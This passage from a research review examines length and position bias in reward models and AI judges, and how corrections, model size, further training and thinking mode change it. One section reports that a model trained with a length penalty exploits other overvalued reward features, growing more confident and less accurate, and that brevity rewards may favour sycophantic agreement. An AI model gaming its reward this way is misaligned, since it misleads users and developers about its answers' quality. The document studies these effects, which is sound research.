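Researchers have tried to reduce the preference for length mainly by changing how the reward model is trained. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from their datasets until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The results were good only on Stack, where the model trained with the balanced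 reward wrote shorter answers than before and won 57% of its comparisons with the standard model.

Other methods change the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score before training the chat model. Another approach estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score. *CoLD* (2025) extends length correction to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution.

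The correlations between answer length and reward score have fallen but not disappeared. A method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared in the paper. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 for reward models it describes as trained to have no length bias, and its own correction didn't lower them. These figures don't show how much bias is left, because longer answers may deserve somewhat higher scores.

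Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their reward models extra training on modified answer pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. For length, this produced pairs in which a concise answer was preferred to a wordy, worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points each for list formatting and flattery, because the models had favoured these features no more than people did and the extra training overcorrected them.

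### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A correction can also succeed on length and do damage elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that a model which can no longer raise its reward by writing more will exploit other features that the reward model overvalues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted an amount proportional to the number of tokens in each answer:

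$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

They ran the training four times at each of three settings of $\lambda$. The table compares no deduction with the largest one.

| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
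| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions of fact | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that score would have considered the correction a success. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the deduction caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

It is less certain that training pressure shifted from length to confidence. Hedging takes words, and Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages it. The model could therefore sound more confident just because it dropped its caveats, rather than because confidence earned a higher score. Either way, readers get shorter answers that sound more confident and are wrong more often.

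Sycophancy is also tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreement requires an explanation. A reward for brevity could therefore also favour agreement, although the training runs produced no significant increase in sycophancy.

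A typical correction measures how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of answers, then subtracts that amount, so the dependence on those answers becomes zero by construction. But the chat model trained with the corrected reward writes different answers, for which the correction may be too weak, too strong or harmful in another way. Lamparth and colleagues' central argument is that no score computed only on the fixed answers can distinguish these outcomes, and they prove that this holds even if the true quality of every answer is known. They constructed four cases with identical test results, including one where the correction was a clean success and one where it went too far.

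They then retested a published correction that subtracts the average effect of length. On AlpacaEval's questions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That figure pools answers to all questions, but choosing the best answer depends only on differences between answers to the same question. When answers to the same question were compared, the correction left the four strongest reward models scoring shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before.

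Correcting for length bias can easily create a bias against long answers. Suppose coding questions get long answers with high scores and small talk gets short answers with low scores, but length makes no difference among answers to the same question. In the pooled data, longer answers still score higher. Subtracting that trend penalises the longer of two answers to a coding question, even though there was no bias to correct.

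Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that its correction had removed one bias without introducing another. Researchers could show this by briefly training a model with the corrected reward and checking its output for quality, length, confidence and flattery.

### Training for brevity and judges that mark down padding

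Each of these corrections could, in principle, help explain the 2026 judges that mark down padding. Penalising a model for each token during training rewards it for leaving out filler. An overcorrected reward model favours the shorter of two answers. Training examples in which the wordy version always loses, such as those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, could teach a model the simple rule that wordiness is bad. And if developers label new training data with judges that mark down padding, the loop that may have made earlier models wordier could make later ones less wordy.

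Like the original account, all four routes assume that what a model learns about writing carries over to judging, but a model trained to write briefly may not prefer brevity in what it reads. The experiments above also used small open models, not GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the other judges in the padding test. Better recognition of redundancy would explain those judges' verdicts equally well, even if developers had not changed how they reward length.

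Researchers could test the step directly with the models Lamparth and colleagues trained. Apart from random variation between runs, these models differ only in the size of the penalty for each token during training. If the models trained with larger penalties marked padded answers down more when used as judges in the padding test, that would show that training for brevity can carry over to judging.

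## Comparisons that change only size, training or thinking time

The order effect fell from 21 verdicts in 100 with GPT-4o to 3 in 100 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Between the two models, OpenAI could have changed the number of parameters, the pretraining text, the preference data, the reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning before an answer, and any of these changes could explain the drop. Lukassen and colleagues, who measured it, write that they can't attribute differences between the models to specific causes because the training data are private and only some of the model sizes are known.

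Comparing judges of similar size still doesn't show why their biases differ. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, showed Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B the same pairs of answers, with the better answer first and then second. Both judges picked the better answer about 86% of the time when it came first. Moving it to second place turned 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts into wrong ones, and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. The small difference in size is unlikely to explain this gap, but the models differ in too many other ways for the result to identify the cause.

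To find a cause, a researcher has to change one property of a judge and keep the rest the same. The experiments that come closest to this mostly use small open models.

### Larger and smaller judges from one family

Yang and colleagues measured position and verbosity bias on LLMBar's 419 misleading pairs. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers swapped positions, while each of the four MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. To measure verbosity bias, they padded answers with a fixed, harmless string. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

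Those drops compare one developer's smallest judge with another developer's models, so they don't isolate size. Within the Qwen3 family, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly raised accuracy on LLMBar, from 46% to 62%. Flip rates fell as accuracy rose across the eight judges, but the four MiniMax models have almost the same accuracy, so the correlation rests on less evidence than eight separate judges would provide. The MiniMax models don't improve with each release. The newest, M2.7, has the highest flip rate of the four, although chance could explain the three-point difference.

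Even the Qwen3 series may vary in more than size. Developers often train small models to imitate a larger one (distillation). If Qwen's developers did this for only some sizes, the models differ in training as well as size. Yang and colleagues describe the series as only an approximate test of size.

In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B is right on 46.3% of LLMBar's pairs, slightly less often than a coin toss. If it were guessing, its answers should vary when it is asked again. Yang and colleagues asked each judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how closely its errors on the same pair agreed, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The Qwen3 judges scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and the MiniMax judges about 0.7. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only to 48.2%. This suggests that the smallest judge can't tell which answer is better,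 but that something in the prompt still determines its choice.

Image judges allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 requests, such as a picture of a family lunch in Chile. Each judge saw the same images in three rotated orders. Both always gave their most probable output, which removes most of the variation between repeated runs. The larger model fit in memory only with compressed weights, so Seo reran the smaller one with the same compression.

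People had already rated how well each image matched its request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows compare the rating of the judge's choice with the average for a random choice.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image chosen | 48.2% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Choice changed between orders | 57.3% | 43.0% | 92% |
| Gain in rating, all requests | 0.044 | 0.097 | 0 |
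| Gain in rating, requests where the choice changed | −0.023 | 0.068 | 0 |

The 92% follows from the number of images. A judge choosing at random picks the same image in all three orders one time in nine when there are three images, and one time in sixteen when there are four.

The 8B judge no longer prefers the first image, but the order still affects its choice on 43% of requests. Better discrimination alone is hard to reconcile with this. The 4B judge chose the first image 20 percentage points more often than chance. The 8B judge changed its choice with the order about three quarters as often, so if the same bias had simply affected fewer of its choices, it should still have favoured the first image by roughly 15 points, but it showed no such preference. The remaining changes must come from something that favours no position overall, such as which image happened to precede another.

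Order affected the smaller judge's choices even when the images were not close to tied. Its choice changed on 63% of requests where people rated the images most alike and on 54% where the ratings differed most. The judge also favoured the first position and not just the letter A, because when Seo replaced the labels A to D with arbitrary two-character codes in a separate run, the 4B judge still picked the first image 52% of the time.

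Seo added the size comparison after seeing the main results and calls it exploratory. It covers one pair of models and a task with pictures, so it doesn't show that text judges lose their bias at the same size. The developers may also have trained the two models differently.

### More training on the same model

Another approach is to compare a model with versions of it that have had further training. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, both started as Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives their accuracy on preference pairs, and the excess per 100 verdicts in two tests, the position swap and one where the prompt includes a claim that most people prefer the worse answer.

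| Judge | Accuracy | Excess after a swap | Excess after a claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 6 | 6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 8 | 26 |
| Clef | 75% | 14 | 27 |

The further training didn't make either judge less accurate, so a loss of ability can't easily explain why both became far easier to sway with a claimed majority. Neither has a smaller order effect than the original model. However, padding the better answer biased a smaller share of the decision models than of the general-purpose judges of 2026.

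These comparisons change more than training, though, because the decision models also receive a different form of request and give no explanation. The form of the request seems to matter at least for Clef, whose average excess over all the tests ranged from 7.7 to 11.8 across three phrasings of the same request. Perplexity Decider's stayed between 11.2 and 11.4. A fairer comparison would ask the original Qwen for its verdict without an explanation and read off the probabilities it gives to A and B.

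Zhou and colleagues kept the output format fixed and changed the training data. They built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, with twelve kinds of misleading feature, including length and position. For length, another model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one. Two annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs, covering seven of the features, and found that the better answer was still better in 97. The study measures bias with the bias sensitivity rate, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong once the misleading feature is present.

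They then trained some judges from Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary pairs of answers. For others, they added rejected answers that GPT-4o had written to contain subtle errors and prominently display one of the misleading features. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, is an estimate of the share of wrong verdicts that became right when the feature was added.

| Judge | Training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, misleading pairs | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
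|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | none | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 32% |
| Written verdict | ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 26% |
| Written verdict | with misleading answers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 47% |
| Score only | ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 24% |
| Score only | with misleading answers | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 53% |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison because they share the same model and training procedure. Adding the misleading answers halved the measured bias, but accuracy fell by one point on the original pairs and from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench. Training can therefore reduce a judge's bias without making it better at finding the right answer.

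The training probably did more than remove the bias. The judge seems to have learned to count the misleading features against an answer. Adding them raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%, whereas a judge that ignored them should have stayed at about the same accuracy. The untrained judge had lost ten points on the same pairs. Most of the misleading features in this benchmark appear on the worse answer, as they did in training, so a judge that penalizes them gains accuracy. The bias sensitivity rate can't detect this penalty because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong.

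The result pools all twelve features, so it doesn't show whether the judges' response to length alone changed direction. The rewriting may also have made some of the worse answers easier to reject. Padding the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did, would show whether these judges now penalise length.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the training with misleading answers to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size both for judges that wrote out their verdicts and for judges that only gave scores. Bias fell noticeably with size in the judges with written verdicts, but it was about equally low at every size in the score-only judges. All of these models had been trained against bias, so the experiment can't show how size affects bias without that training.

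Preference for length might also depend on the training a model had before it became a reward model. Zhou and colleagues tested reward models built on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Lengthening the worse answer and shortening the better one overturned 31.8% of correct verdicts with the base version, 38.2% with the instruction-tuned version, and 30.8% with Tülu 3, a version with further reinforcement learning. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

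The reward model built on the base model was not much less affected, which suggests that earlier preference training was not the main source of the bias. The base model could still have picked up the bias while being made into a reward model, since that is also training on preferences, or it could have had the bias from pretraining. Following a judge through its training stages is more informative. Nik Khah and Bahreini did this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and found that the response to length changed during training, but not always towards longer texts.

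### Thinking switched on and off

Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, so researchers can vary thinking time without changing the weights. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared the two modes of Qwen3-4B on RewardBench with the same prompts. The table shows the results with thinking off and then on.

| Type of question | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Verdicts kept after a swap, off | Verdicts kept after a swap, on |
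|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Thinking made the judge more consistent on the kinds of question where it also improved accuracy. On ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time, consistency didn't change. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose by 19 points and consistency by 20. The discrimination model predicts this pattern if thinking helps a judge see the difference between two answers without changing its preference for a position. Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is automatic, as it was on JudgeBench.

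Thinking also helped in the padding test. When a model lengthened the rejected answer, the judge kept 73.86% of its verdicts without thinking and 83.48% with it. These are averages over hard chat and reasoning questions, the only types in that test.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, by chance or because of general sensitivity to the prompt. The study didn't resend identical prompts, but it did add an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants, for example that it volunteers at an animal shelter. The number of verdicts that changed with this sentence gives a rough estimate of how many would have changed anyway.

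| Change to the prompt, hard chat and reasoning | Verdicts changed, thinking off | Verdicts changed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 15.7% | 7.2% |
| Position swap | 25.4% | 11.8% |
| Longer rejected answer | 26.1% | 16.5% |
| Swap, beyond the irrelevant sentence | 9.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Longer answer, beyond the irrelevant sentence | 10.4 points | 9.4 points |

After this allowance, thinking halves the order effect but barely reduces the effect of padding. Most of the apparent gain in the padding test may come from verdicts becoming steadier in general. The calculation is crude, because the irrelevant sentence could itself affect verdicts and the padding test used only questions with checkable answers. The two modes also ran at slightly different temperatures, 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it. Still, the calculation suggests that thinking doesn't necessarily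 affect both biases in the same way.

By contrast, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that asking older judges for a short explanation first made severe position bias more common. They looked at the probabilities that GPT-4o and three smaller judges gave to each possible verdict.

The likely reason is that writing an explanation commits the judge to one line of argument. Suppose a judge gives the first slot a probability of 0.6 in both orders. This is a mild lean, and averaging the two orders gives each answer 0.5. If the judge starts by writing an argument for whichever answer is in the first slot, that probability may rise to 0.99 in both orders. The flip rate counts one reversal in either case, but the judge is far more confident in its two contradictory verdicts when it writes the explanation.

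Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing of the probabilities. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench answers, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. They also compared accuracy, averaging the probabilities over both orders. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% without an explanation to 88.6% with one, while that of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68.6% to 74.2%.

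The two studies can both be right, since a judge could reverse fewer verdicts while becoming more extreme on those it still reverses. Their judges also reasoned differently. Qwen3-4B had a built-in thinking mode, while the judges in the study by Wang and colleagues were prompted to write a brief explanation.

The effect of thinking also depends on training, because a model has to learn how to reason about two answers. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their judge to give only a verdict and others to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The bias sensitivity rate was 14.3% without reasoning, 14.1% with reasoning copied from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1's and 10.8% with GPT-4o's. Writing out reasoning helped little by itself, and most of the reduction in bias depended on which model the judge imitated.

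### Whether a change of direction points to training

The direction of a bias can also help separate the causes. If a judge favours longer answers only when it can't tell which is better, then getting better at telling them apart should shrink that preference to zero but not reverse it. Padding helped an answer when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge and hurt it with the judges of 2026. On this argument, training must have changed what the newer judges prefer.

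That conclusion holds only if padding leaves the quality of an answer unchanged. Suppose a judge has a fixed pull $b$ towards the longer answer, padding lowers the answer's quality by $d$, and $k$ is how well the judge sees differences in quality. Padding then changes the log-odds that the answer wins by

$$b - kd.$$

The table shows the result for $b = 0.5$.

| How well the judge sees quality ($k$) | Effect if padding does no harm ($d = 0$) | Effect if padding does slight harm ($d = 0.1$) |
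|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If padding does no harm, its effect stays positive, and it decides fewer verdicts only because the judge detects other differences more accurately. If padding does even slight harm, a judge with an unchanged bias toward length will start to score padded answers lower once it assesses quality accurately enough, so capability alone can reverse the direction of the effect. For redundant text, $d$ is probably above zero.

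The accuracy figures from Lukassen and colleagues weaken this explanation. Before padding, GPT-4o was slightly better than the five judges of 2026 at picking the better answer. If general ability to see quality produced the penalty, GPT-4o should have penalised padding at least as much as they did, but its choices barely changed. Similarly, seven of the eight decision models were right on at least 96% of the original pairs, but most of the eight didn't meet the criterion for a bias against padding.

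Still, accuracy near 100% leaves little room to distinguish judges, and recognising redundancy may be a separate skill from recognising the clearer of two answers. Where the newer judges disagree with the dataset's labels, their choices may also sometimes be better justified than the labels. So the comparison suggests a change in what judges have learned to value, but it doesn't rule out that they have become better at noticing filler.

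The prompt's instruction to ignore length further complicates the argument. A judge that followed it perfectly would show no effect of length, but one that tried to follow it could overcorrect and favour the shorter answer. That would be a learned response to the instruction, not necessarily a preference for brevity. Running the padding test without the instruction would show how much the instruction contributes.

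Even if a reversal comes from training, it may not come from preference training. Developers could have penalised long outputs during reinforcement learning, or trained the model on another model's concise answers. A bias that fades to zero also doesn't necessarily mean the judge has become better at telling good answers from bad ones, since Zhou and colleagues reduced bias by changing the training data while accuracy stayed nearly the same. The newer judges' small order effects could likewise come from training on pairs shown in both orders, if their developers did this.

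### Why the causes can't be given percentages

These experiments don't support an estimate of how much of the remaining bias comes from training and how much from a lack of capability, because they use different models and measures and rarely change only one variable.

Even with better data, the discrimination model gives no unique way to divide an improvement between a weaker pull ($b$) and better discrimination ($k$), because the flip rate depends on the ratio $b/k$. Suppose a new judge has half the old one's pull and sees quality twice as well. If the old judge has $b = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the flip rate falls from 38% to 10%. Halving $b$ first takes it from 38% to 20%, and doubling $k$ then takes it to 10%. Doubling $k$ first produces the same two drops, so whichever change is calculated first accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and the other for one third.

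A researcher could average over the two orders, but that would be a convention for dividing credit, not a measurement of two separate amounts of bias. The researcher would also need to know how $b$ and $k$ had changed, which can't be determined from verdicts alone.

Changing a judge's size, training or thinking time doesn't necessarily change only one of these two quantities. The larger image judge was better at judging quality and also stopped favouring the first slot. Training can teach a model to judge better, to distrust wordy answers or both. An experiment could still train two sizes of one model on two sets of preference data and test all four judges on the same pairs. That would show how much each change altered the bias in those judges and whether the effect of the data depended on size, but the results might not hold for another model or another set of answers.
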